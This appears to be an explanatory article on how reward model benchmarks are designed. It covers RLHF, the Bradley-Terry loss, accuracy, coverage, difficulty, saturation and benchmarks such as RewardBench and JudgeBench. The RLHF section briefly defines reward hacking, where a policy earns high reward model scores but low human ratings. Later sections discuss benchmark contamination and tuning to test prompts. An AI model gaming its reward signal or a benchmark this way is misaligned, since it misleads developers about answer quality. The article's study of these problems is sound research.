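# Benchmark design for reward models: task coverage and difficulty

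## What a reward model is and how a benchmark tests it

A reward model is a program, usually a large language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and rates how good the answer is. Developers use it to train or steer the model that writes the answers, called the policy. A training run produces far more answers than people could read, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons and fit a reward model to them to stand in for human raters. A reward model benchmark contains prompts with answers whose order of quality its makers already know, and it measures how often the reward model puts them in that order.

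### Training and selection

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy to raise its reward model score. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the standard recipe when they built OpenAI's InstructGPT. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, and a reward model learned to predict which answer in a pair a person would pick. In the last step the policy wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely. For each answer, the quantity that PPO raises is essentially

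r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The current policy gives that answer probability π(y | x), and a frozen copy of the policy from before this step gives it probability π₀(y | x). β sets the weight of the penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the frozen copy. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) found the penalty useful against reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores from the reward model but low scores from people.

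In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. The policy itself stays unchanged. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives an example with four answers whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect scorer picks the first. If a scorer gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality drops to about 0.74.

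Selection depends only on how answers to the same prompt compare with each other. Landesberg tested a judge whose scores correlated moderately (0.47) with reference scores over 5,000 prompts. Using its scores to choose among four answers to each prompt captured only 21% of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Much of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts had drawn good answers in general, which does not help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. This is a good reason to build benchmarks from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a better answer (chosen) and a worse one (rejected).

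### Scalar reward models and judges

The usual reward model in RLHF is scalar, meaning that it returns a single number and generates no text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the common design, in which developers take a language model and attach a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a score.

A judge, also called a generative reward model, gives its evaluation in text. The user supplies instructions, the question and one or more answers, and the judge typically writes a short comparison followed by a verdict. Lambert reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, an early test of chat models. Under these instructions, the judge should weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, disregard the length and order of the answers, and finish with a code for "A", "B" or a tie.

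Such instructions do not reliably work, and the order of the answers can still change the judge's verdict. A scalar model scores each answer separately, so order does not affect its scores. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on legal questions by running every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and averaging the results. A judge can also score each answer separately, but its scores may be coarse. Landesberg's judge, GPT-5, used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100, so two thirds of the pairs of similar answers tied.

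Whether scalar or generative reward models rank answers better depends on the test. On *LegalRewardBench*, Claude Opus 4.7, a general model used as a judge, scored 86.9%, while the best model trained specifically for reward modeling scored 78.3%. On *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which tests differing user preferences, scalar models led among models of similar size. Neither result shows the effect of the design alone, because the models also differ in training data and, in the legal test, greatly in size. *RRC* (2026) controlled for both by training one model of each kind from the same small language model on the same preference data. The generative model ranked answers much better, but using its output as the score in reinforcement learning brought only marginal improvement.

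### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from pairs, a scalar model needs a rule that connects two scores to one human choice. Almost all of them use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / ( exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) ) = σ(r_A − r_B)

P(A beats B) is the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, r_A and r_B are their scores, and exp(r) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power r. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a probability.

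If a reward model scores two answers 2.0 and 1.0, it predicts that people will pick the first about 73% of the time, because exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(1.0)) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, since only the difference counts, and equal scores give 50%. A score of 2.0 on its own therefore doesn't show whether an answer is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device."

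Training adjusts the model so that the choices people actually made become probable. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

L(θ) = −log σ( r_θ(x, y_c) − r_θ(x, y_r) )

where θ stands for the model's adjustable weights, r_θ for the score it gives with those weights, x for the prompt, y_c for the chosen answer, y_r for the rejected one and log for the natural logarithm. If the chosen answer has the score of 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose the other answer, it is 1.31. Training lowers the average over all pairs.

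The formula puts every answer to a prompt on one scale and treats disagreement between people as noise. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

### From one item to an accuracy score

Suppose a benchmark contains the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" with the chosen answer "Green" and the rejected answer "Brown". The testing software passes the prompt and "Green" to the reward model and records a score of 2.0, then passes the same prompt with "Brown" and records 1.0. The chosen answer has the higher score, so the item counts as correct. A judge would receive both answers at once, and the item would count as correct if its verdict named "Green". (The prompt comes from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, who use it in a harder form, with several right colors that must all score above every wrong one.)

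Here are four such items with invented scores:

| Prompt | Chosen | Score | Rejected | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a color of the rainbow | Green | 2.0 | Brown | 1.0 | correct |
| What is 7 × 8? | 56 | 3.1 | 54 | 3.0 | correct |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | 0.4 | Sydney | 1.1 | wrong |
| How many legs has a spider? | Eight | 1.7 | Six | −0.5 | correct |

Three of the four are correct, so the accuracy is 75%. Zhou and Li write the general rule as

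accuracy = (1/M) · Σ 1[ r(x_i, c_i) > r(x_i, d_i) ]

where M is the number of items, x_i, c_i and d_i are the prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer of item i, the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not, and Σ adds up the results. The size of the gap plays no part: the multiplication item passes by a tenth of a point and counts as much as the spider.

Accuracy should be compared with the chance level, the accuracy expected from random picking, which is 50% with two answers and 25% with four. A model can score below chance. On *RMGAP*, a small judge model that scored answers one at a time got 43.8% on pairs, probably because the correct answer must score strictly higher, so ties count as errors.

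### Coverage

Coverage is the share of real-world tasks, users and answer types that a benchmark represents. Of the prompts that customers sent to InstructGPT, 46% were requests to generate text, 12% were open questions, 11% were brainstorming and 8% were chat, while the rest included rewriting and summarizing. A benchmark of mathematics and code would miss most of these uses. Users also want different kinds of answers. In one *RMGAP* item about the meaning of "armed robbery", one request calls for a precise legal definition and another for a casual explanation aimed at teenagers.

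Poor coverage can change which reward model looks best. The company Skywork has released two scalar models of about 8 billion parameters, one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and one on Alibaba's Qwen3. The RM-Bench figures below come from the comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026), and the rest come from Malik and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Zhou and Li.

| Benchmark | Matter | Llama version | Qwen version |
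|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | chat, mathematics, code, safety | 92.8% | 82.6% |
| *RewardBench 2* | six domains | 84.1% | 78.4% |
| *LegalRewardBench* | legal work in Chinese | 70.9% | 78.1% |
| *RMGAP*, pairs | fit to a user's stated wishes | 68.0% | 70.0% |

The Llama version scores clearly higher on the two general benchmarks and lower on the other two. Language may explain the legal result, but it is unlikely to explain the small difference on *RMGAP*, whose prompts are in English. A law firm in China that chose its reward model from the first two rows would have chosen the weaker one for legal work.

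### Difficulty

An item's difficulty is how often current reward models get it wrong, provided its label is correct. A mislabeled item also produces many "errors", because models that judge it correctly are marked wrong.

Much of a comparison's difficulty depends on how close the two answers are in quality. Touvron and colleagues asked raters how much better the preferred answer was and split their test results by rating. Their safety reward model was right on 94.3% of pairs with a "significantly better" answer, 76.3% of those marked "better", 65.7% of those marked "slightly better", and 55.3% of those where the difference was negligible or the rater unsure. Three years later, Landesberg found the same pattern with GPT-5, from 66.3% on small gaps to 94.1% on large ones. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, point out that the Bradley-Terry formula implies this pattern, since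 the probability of preferring either answer approaches 50% as the gap in quality goes to zero.

An easy question can therefore make a hard item. One prompt in *RewardBench 2* asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The rejected answers give the meaning correctly but leave out some of the emojis. The Llama-based Skywork model was right only 66.3% of the time on the set of items with such precise instructions. Another prompt asks a much more demanding question, about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. Its rejected answers discuss something else, such as the environmental effects, and the same model scored 98.4% on the set that includes this prompt.

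Harder prompts can produce pairs of answers that are easier to judge. Brocai and Becker argue that when only some models can handle a question, the answers differ widely in quality, and a competent judge has little trouble telling which is better. If all the models fail, the answers are closer in quality again. Brocai and Becker advise designers to choose prompts based on how much the answers vary in quality. Their experiments used rankings of school texts and student essays, so the size of the effect for chatbot answers is still unknown.

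Researchers also disagree about how much close pairs should count. Touvron and colleagues held that accuracy on clearly different answers mattered most for improving their chat model. Brocai and Becker show that mistakes on close pairs do little harm to an overall ranking, though they concede that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and tasks get harder. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025), which tests reward models for software agents, uses mostly medium-difficulty pairs, on the grounds that very easy pairs fail to separate models and very hard ones also measure them badly.

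### Saturation

A benchmark stops being informative when all leading models do well on it. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level that seems attainable. If the scores are that close but far below the attainable level, the benchmark has stagnated, and the scores of better models may separate again. They examined 60 language model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated.

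Their index of saturation is

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference, meaning the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce. S is close to 1 when the top five sit within the noise. For a test of 2,500 items with scores of 95% and 93%, S comes to 0.84, which counts as high. That result depends on a choice, however. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error as if a test had only the square root of its real number of items, here 50. With all 2,500, S would be practically zero. The index is more dependable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for declaring any one of them finished.

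A benchmark needs difficult tasks to stay useful as models improve and broad coverage to represent ordinary use, but a single benchmark may not achieve both. The first RewardBench covered chat, safety and reasoning, but models that led on it scored 20 or more points lower on its successor. Even on a broad and difficult benchmark, a high score may not mean a better reward model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that a reward model's accuracy may not match its performance in selecting responses or training policies. Malik and colleagues found that some of the top scorers on their own benchmark did little to improve the policies trained with them.

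## Why broad benchmarks become easy and hard ones narrow

Two benchmarks from 2024 show the trade-off between breadth and difficulty. The first RewardBench covered chat, safety, mathematics and code, but within about a year the leading models scored around 95% on it. JudgeBench was much harder, but it contains only questions whose answers a program can check. Four constraints make it hard to build a benchmark that is both broad and difficult. Old datasets and weak models supply varied material cheaply, but most of the resulting pairs are easy. Hard pairs need trustworthy labels, which are easiest to get where an answer is either right or wrong. Money spent on careful checking is not available for covering more domains. In open-ended tasks, people often disagree about which of two close answers is better.

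### Reused data and unequal models

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, assembled 2,985 pairs in four categories, mostly by adapting tests that already existed.

| Category | Pairs | Typical chosen and rejected answers | Best score, March 2024 | Best score since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | a strong model's answer and a weak model's answer | 98.0% | 99.4% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | a good answer and one that fits a slightly different prompt | 69.8% | 91.4% |
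| Safety | 740 | a refusal and a harmful answer, or a useful answer and a needless refusal | 89.9% | 93.0% |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | correct code and the same code with a bug, or a right and a wrong solution in mathematics | 92.1% | 99.0% |

The Chat category shows why pairs that take little work to make are easy to judge. In 100 of its pairs, the chosen answer comes from GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best models available, and the rejected one from Alpaca 7B, a small chat model from 2023. Another 28 pairs match an answer rated 10 with an answer rated 1. Anyone can make thousands of such pairs on any subject by running two models on a list of prompts, and the label is nearly always right because the gap in quality is so large. A reward model with only 1.4 billion parameters got 88.5% of the Chat pairs right, but on Chat Hard it got 47.8%, slightly below chance.

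Chat Hard is difficult mainly because of 319 adversarial pairs from an earlier test called LLMBar. The rejected answers in these pairs are fluent and well organized but respond to a slightly different request. Starling-RM-34B, the overall leader in March 2024, was right on 91.9% of the pairs whose answers differed modestly in rating, but on 31.3% of one adversarial set. The adversarial pairs took deliberate work to build, and they make up about a tenth of the benchmark.

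Lambert and colleagues meant the subsets to vary in difficulty and expected many models to score close to 100% on some of them. An easy subset is still useful for catching a broken reward model, but it can't help a developer choose between two good ones.

Reuse may also have made the Reasoning category easier than its design suggests. Many of its code pairs differ by only one or two tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), and models in 2024 scored from 35% to 97% on the category. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) considered the category saturated and thought the likely reason was contamination, meaning that models had trained on material that overlaps with the test. The mathematics pairs come from PRM800K, a public dataset that developers often use to train reward models. Tan and colleagues did not measure the overlap, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

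The leading models had also become very similar. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. Across 31 open models, they also found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, average scores on newer benchmarks could rise, fall or stay the same. Some of the progress on RewardBench was therefore probably specific to the kind of response pairs it contains.

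### Labels for hard pairs

Tan and colleagues wanted JudgeBench to contain pairs that strong judges would get wrong. They took both answers in each pair from the same model because, with answers from different models, the weaker model's mistakes might be too easy to spot, and a judge might respond to a model's style or favor its own answers.

The method starts with questions that have known answers. The knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level exam questions in 14 subjects, the logic puzzles and competition mathematics from LiveBench, and the programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program checked every answer. Tan and colleagues discarded the questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and took one correct and one incorrect answer from each of the rest. They reasoned that a model that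 can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

The program sometimes rejected a correct solution because of its formatting, which would have produced a pair with two right answers. So Tan and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, grade the solutions again, and dropped every answer on which it disagreed with the program. This left 350 pairs, with 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on code.

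Judges saw each pair twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, and failed if their verdicts conflicted. Here are some of the results:

| Model | Type | Accuracy on the GPT-4o pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | judge | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | judge | 56.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | scalar reward model | 64.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | judge | 64.3% |
| o1-preview | judge that reasons at length | 75.4% |
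| o3-mini, high effort | judge that reasons at length | 80.9% |

A judge that guessed each verdict at random would pass only 25% of the pairs, because it must choose correctly in both orders. GPT-4o's 50.9% is therefore better than random guessing, although Tan and colleagues describe it as no better. The random baseline is 50% only for scalar models, whose scores do not depend on the order. Because the baselines differ, the equal scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Skywork model do not show that the two judge equally well.

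Difficulty also depends on which model wrote the answers. Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's answers to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o also scored lower on Claude's pairs (53.9%) than on its own (56.6%), perhaps because Claude, the stronger model, makes less obvious mistakes.

The method that makes the labels reliable also keeps the benchmark narrow. It works on any dataset with known answers and an automatic way to check them, but most everyday requests have neither. For example, no program can decide which of two cover letters is better. Tan and colleagues say a judge should check first whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. JudgeBench tests correctness, so it could never pair two correct explanations, one clear and one confusing.

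Hard exam questions also become easier as models improve. When Tan and colleagues asked models to solve the JudgeBench questions rather than judge the answers, the overall scores were almost the same. GPT-4o scored 54.6% as a solver and 56.6% as a judge, and Claude scored 64.6% and 64.3%. Judging was easier than solving in mathematics and harder in code. If the two abilities generally rise together, a benchmark like this stays hard only as long as its questions are hard to solve. The coding part is no longer hard, since o3-mini judged all 42 pairs correctly.

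### The annotation budget

People can label pairs that no program can check, but hard pairs take them a long time. Tan and colleagues warn that annotators who lack expertise or time may pick the longer or more plausible answer. Liu and colleagues used a more careful process to collect training data, which is much the same work as labeling pairs for a benchmark. Their annotators followed written guidelines for each type of task, used a search engine to check facts, and had a language model run code to see whether it worked. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves.

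People could label only a small part of the 40 million pairs. About one million went through the stage that involved people, and language models labeled many of those too. Models alone sorted the other 39 million or so.

A benchmark's designers face the same choice with smaller numbers. As an invented example, suppose they can pay for 6,000 judgments. With one judgment per pair, they can cover 20 domains with 300 pairs each. With five judgments per pair, they can cover only four domains of that size. If they then drop half of the pairs because the judges disagree or the pairs are too easy for the models, careful checking will have reduced coverage from 20 domains to two.

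Reusing old data avoids this expense because someone else has already paid for the labels. RewardBench's code pairs, 164 in each of six programming languages, came from an existing collection of correct and faulty programs.

Using AI to label new pairs is also cheap, but it works poorly for a difficult benchmark, because the pairs that the labeling model gets right are by definition not difficult for that model. The way around this is to give the labeling model something that the tested models will not have, such as a reference answer, a search engine or the result of running the code, but this again favors tasks with facts to check.

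### Disagreement between people

Spending more on annotation does not always produce better labels. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which several people compared the same two answers. Annotators preferred different answers on 45.6% of the pairs. Agreement was much higher on harmlessness, where all annotators gave the same verdict on 87.1% of the items.

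Annotators disagreed to a similar degree in HelpSteer2, where several people rated each answer on its own from 0 to 4. Their ratings differed by two points or more on 43.5% of answers for helpfulness and 42.0% for correctness. Correctness is therefore a reliable basis for labels when a program or reference answer can verify it, but much less reliable when the labels depend on annotators' impressions.

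Disagreement limits the score that a reward model can reach. Let pᵢ be the share of people who prefer the first answer in pair i, and suppose the label is the verdict of one randomly chosen person. The best possible reward model always picks the more popular answer, so its expected accuracy is

maximum accuracy = (1/M) · Σ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ)

where M is the number of pairs. If people split 60 to 40 on every pair, no model can expect to score more than 60%. Lambert and colleagues cite limits of 60% to 70% for the older preference test sets that developers used before RewardBench. A leading score of 65% on such a set looks like great difficulty, but the models may have nothing left to learn from it.

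Labeling pairs by the majority vote of many people raises the limit. With enough votes, the 60–40 pair gets a stable label, and a perfect predictor of majority taste could score 100%. But two people in five would still disagree with that label, and a developer may not want a reward model that treats their preference as a mistake.

Lambert and colleagues mostly avoided the problem in RewardBench by choosing pairs with a verifiable reason for the label, such as a bug or a false statement. This gave them clean labels, but it also meant that the pairs from ordinary conversation mostly had an obvious winner or a trick. RewardBench has few close calls between two decent answers, which a reward model encounters constantly in training. In Zhou and Li's *RMGAP*, the prompt instead states what the user wants, so that two people with different tastes can agree on which answer fits the request.

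### Scores then and now

The table below compares six benchmarks. The item counts, except for JudgeBench, come from *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). For RewardBench and JudgeBench, the early score is the best from around the time of release. For the other four, it is the highest score Liu and colleagues list for a model already available when the benchmark appeared. The last column gives the highest score in five papers from 2026, the latest from November.

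| Benchmark | Task range | Items | Early top score | Top score in 2026 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (2024) | chat, mathematics, code, safety | 2,985 | 84.0% (Starling-RM-34B) | 95.5% (DeepSeek-V3.2) |
| RM-Bench (2024) | chat, mathematics, code, safety | 11,943 | 74.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 93.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| RMB (2024) | helpfulness, including code; harmlessness | 14,725 | 73.8% (GPT-4o) | 83.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2) |
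| JudgeBench (2024) | knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code | 350 | 75.4% (o1-preview) | 73.4% (Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B) |
| PPE (2024) | chat, exam questions, precise instructions, code | 22,991 | 68.3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 76.4% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| *RewardBench 2* (2025) | facts, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance, ties | 1,865 | 76.7% (Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B) | 86.8% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |

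Starling's published RewardBench average of 81.5% includes a fifth section of older preference tests, which later papers leave out. Its four category scores average 84.0%. The before and after RMB scores use different scoring methods, since the same older Skywork model gets 66.6% from Liu and colleagues and 74.4% from Zhang and colleagues. On *RewardBench 2*, Zhang and colleagues report 92.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but they compare answers two at a time, which is easier than the official task of picking the best of four. The 86.8% in the table leaves out the ties domain.

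JudgeBench has not become harder. The 2026 papers mostly compare dedicated reward models of moderate size, while a large reasoning model scored the 75.4%. The best result for a named model is still o3-mini's 80.9%, from 2025. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 83.4% and, on the GPT-4o and Claude pairs combined, 87.4%. None of the papers tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the true maximum is probably even higher.

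Zhang and colleagues tested old and new models in the same way, which allows a cleaner comparison. Scores rose by 21.4 points on RM-Bench, 14.7 on PPE and 9.5 on RMB between a Skywork model from 2024 and the better of two judges released in December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The newer judges are plainly better, but the score on RewardBench rose by only 1.6 points, from 93.9% to 95.5%.

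The five highest RewardBench scores in these papers are 95.5%, 95.3%, 95.1%, 95.0% and 94.3%. These scores give a value of about 0.92 on the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues, where 1 means that the top five are indistinguishable. RM-Bench covers the same four areas with much subtler pairs, but this delayed saturation by little more than a year, and its scores are now also close to the maximum.

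Researchers still report results on the first RewardBench. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used it in November 2026 as one of two main tests and described it as widely used. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) called it the most widely used benchmark of its kind but noted its known biases.

Researchers still use RewardBench partly out of habit, but it also has practical advantages. Chen and colleagues compare their models with 17 others, many of them from 2024, and nearly everyone has a score on RewardBench. It also still separates small models. The generative reward models in their comparison score from 78.3% to 87.2%, well short of the maximum. A benchmark can be saturated for the leading models but still informative for an 8-billion-parameter model that a university group can afford to train. However, Liu and colleagues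 found that gains on RewardBench often failed to carry over to other tests, which weakens the case for using it. Wang and colleagues dropped it from their evaluation in September 2026 and used the other five benchmarks in the table.

### Logic or cost

A benchmark can be both broad and hard. For example, someone could build a hard, correctly labeled set of pairs for each of 50 domains and combine the sets. Reuse, label checking and limited budgets make this difficult in practice, but a team with enough time from enough experts could overcome all three.

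One case where money is not enough is a domain in which people still disagree after looking carefully. Some pairs of poems or jokes, for example, may have no right label. This rules out some pairs but seldom a whole domain, because even a poem can have the wrong number of lines or ignore the requested subject.

A benchmark that matches how often each kind of pair occurs in use, as well as the range of tasks, will be easy if most pairs in use are easy. Suppose 80% of the pairs are easy and models get 98% of them right, while 20% are hard and models get 60% of them right. A representative sample then gives an accuracy of 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 60% = 90.4%, which looks nearly saturated. Removing the easy pairs makes the benchmark harder but less like ordinary use, and it can change which model scores highest. Wu and colleagues found that on RM-Bench, judges did better on the hard comparisons and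 scalar models did better on the easy ones. A designer can avoid the problem by reporting results for easy and hard pairs separately.

A single benchmark that was both broad and hard would show that breadth and difficulty are logically compatible, whatever it cost to build. It would have to include open-ended tasks such as writing and advice as well as mathematics and code. Leading models would have to fall well short of the attainable score in every domain, and independent annotators would have to confirm the labels. Building such a benchmark for about the price of a narrow one would show that cost is no real obstacle either. But if extra experts and extra time left people just as divided over close pairs in most open-ended domains, more money would not resolve the conflict between breadth and difficulty.

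Of the six, *RewardBench 2* comes closest to being both broad and hard. Malik and colleagues collected new prompts from people instead of reusing old tests, and their benchmark is broader and much harder than the original. But short written guides removed some of that difficulty. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 100 labeled cases from each domain and had it write a short guide to judging that domain. With these guides in its prompt and no further training, DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 68.3% to 86.8% on cases not used to write them. Its safety score rose from 68.0% to 96.4%. Since a page of instructions helped this much, the model could probably already tell the answers apart but lacked information about which one the benchmark's makers would prefer.

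## Choosing tasks and prompts

Designers can decide what a benchmark covers in three main ways. They can list the skills that a reward model should recognize, such as factual accuracy or correct mathematics. They can sample the requests that people send to chatbots. Or they can list the situations in which people use chatbots, such as translating a contract or asking for medical advice, and collect requests for each.

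A benchmark built from a list of skills has enough items per skill for a reliable score, but it omits any skill the designers didn't think of. A random sample of requests shows how common each kind is, but it contains few rare requests, even those where a mistake would do great harm. If one request in a thousand mentions self-harm, a sample of 2,000 will contain about two. Designers can make sure such requests are included by working from a list of situations, but the benchmark then overstates how common they are.

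### Situations in use: RMB

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) started from situations because people want different things in different settings. A short answer suits a request for a summary but not necessarily a request for a story. A question about committing a violent crime calls for a firm refusal, while a message about self-harm also calls for compassion.

The RMB benchmark covers 49 scenarios. Of these, 37 concern helpfulness and fall under 12 tasks adapted from the categories in the InstructGPT paper. The translation task, for instance, is divided into general, technical and literary translation. The other 12 scenarios concern harmlessness and include privacy, weapons, hate and self-harm.

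The prompts come mainly from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Zhou and colleagues removed long conversations, near-duplicates and, except for translation, anything not in English. Two language models and human checkers sorted the requests for help into tasks, and at least one person checked every prompt. The team then dropped prompts that a weak model handled well, which left 2,134 prompts for helpfulness and 1,021 for harmlessness.

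The resulting mix of tasks differs from ordinary use. Requests to generate text make up 46% of InstructGPT's prompts but only 11% of RMB's helpfulness prompts, while code and reasoning make up about 12% each. The difference may come partly from WildChat's users being different people from InstructGPT's customers, and partly from the removal of easy prompts. A benchmark can include a task without giving it the same weight as in ordinary use.

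Labeling so many scenarios by hand would have been expensive, so Zhou and colleagues used AI ratings. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features that a good answer should have, then rated answers from a range of models on a five-point scale. Zhou and colleagues then paired answers with different ratings. Three people compared a random sample of these pairs and agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. RMB therefore covers many scenarios, but people disagree with about a quarter of its labels. GPT-4o, a close relative of GPT-4, came first overall, perhaps partly because the two have similar preferences.

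The detailed scenarios revealed weaknesses that an average score would hide. In scenarios about sex, some leading reward models were right more than 70% of the time and others did worse than chance. All of them were weak on privacy and intellectual property.

Zhou and colleagues also report that the top ten models' rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, with a correlation of −0.57. Looking only at the top ten probably exaggerates the conflict, because a model that is weak on one goal can reach the top ten only by being strong on the other. Across all 19 models in their results, accuracy on the two sets of pairs has a positive correlation of about 0.7.

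### Skills and real requests: RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues combined a list of skills with real requests. They began with unreleased prompts that WildChat users had agreed to share. They rated the text with a program called QuRater, identified each prompt's topic with a classifier, and read prompts themselves before assigning them to domains. They also made sure that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty widely used tests of language models. This process produced about 3,000 prompts, which further checking and filtering cut to 1,865.

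| Domain | Items | Source of prompts | What it tests | Why it was added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | WildChat | spotting invented facts and basic errors | existing benchmarks did not capture this skill |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | WildChat, with an added constraint | obeying exact demands, such as "Answer without the letter u" | existing benchmarks did not capture this skill |
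| Math | 183 | WildChat | problems from middle school physics to college calculus | to improve on the mathematics in RewardBench and RM-Bench |
| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot, an existing dataset | knowing when to refuse and when to help | to improve on the older safety sets |
| Focus | 495 | WildChat | preferring answers that stay on the question | to improve on Chat Hard |
| Ties | 102 | written by the researchers with help from AI | treating several right answers alike | a new kind of test |

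The four domains built on WildChat contain 1,313 items, or about 70% of the benchmark, but they are not a plain sample of what people ask. In the prompt about the root meaning of "politics", for example, a user wrote the question and the researchers added the demand for emojis. Outside the Ties domain, the researchers also kept a prompt only if it had one right answer and three wrong ones, so the final item counts don't show how often people make each kind of request.

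The need for clear labels also narrows coverage in the safety domain. CoCoNot categorizes requests that a model should not simply comply with. Malik and colleagues left out four of these categories, including subjective questions and requests that treat the model as a person, because developers still disagree about the right response. RewardBench 2 also has no separate domain for code, which accounted for 984 pairs in the first RewardBench.

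### Contamination and unseen prompts

A reward model trained on benchmark data may have memorized which answer is better without being able to rank the answers in a new pair. Reusing prompts makes this contamination more likely, because popular tests spread through the public datasets that developers train on.

Reusing questions also weakens the evidence that a benchmark is useful. Suppose a reward model benchmark takes its questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and researchers then show that high-scoring reward models produce policies that do well on MATH. The agreement may come from the shared questions and may not hold for other mathematics. The correctness part of PPE has this problem because its questions come from five established tests, including MATH.

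According to Malik and colleagues, RM-Bench, ReWordBench and M-RewardBench all build on the prompts of the first RewardBench. RM-Bench changes the style and length of the answers, ReWordBench adds typos and paraphrases, and M-RewardBench translates the text. Tuning a reward model to the shared prompts could therefore raise its scores on all four benchmarks, so good results on all four are not independent evidence of quality.

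Malik and colleagues found a possible sign of such tuning. Scores on the old and new RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones they had trained themselves. This would happen if outside developers had fitted their models to the old version. But published models also vary more in their training, and many score close together near the top of the old benchmark, which would weaken the correlation even without tuning.

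With unreleased prompts, a reward model that is older than the benchmark cannot have memorized its items. The overlap check also makes it fairer to compare benchmark scores with the results of policies on those twenty tests. However, the protection has gaps:

- The 450 safety prompts come from a dataset that was already public.
- Once the benchmark is public, developers can train on its prompts, or keep whichever version of their model scores best on them.
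- A model can learn a benchmark's conventions without seeing the tested items, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did from the short guides of Yue and colleagues.
- New prompts do not remove bias toward particular answers. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor text from the language model they were built on, so they took answers from 20 different models.

### Other languages

RewardBench and RMB are almost entirely in English. For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated the first RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate, including Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Ukrainian. People then checked translations, and the team removed prompts with several errors or with ideas specific to English. This left 2,869 pairs per language. Another 800 pairs test how well reward models judge translations, bringing the total to 66,787 items.

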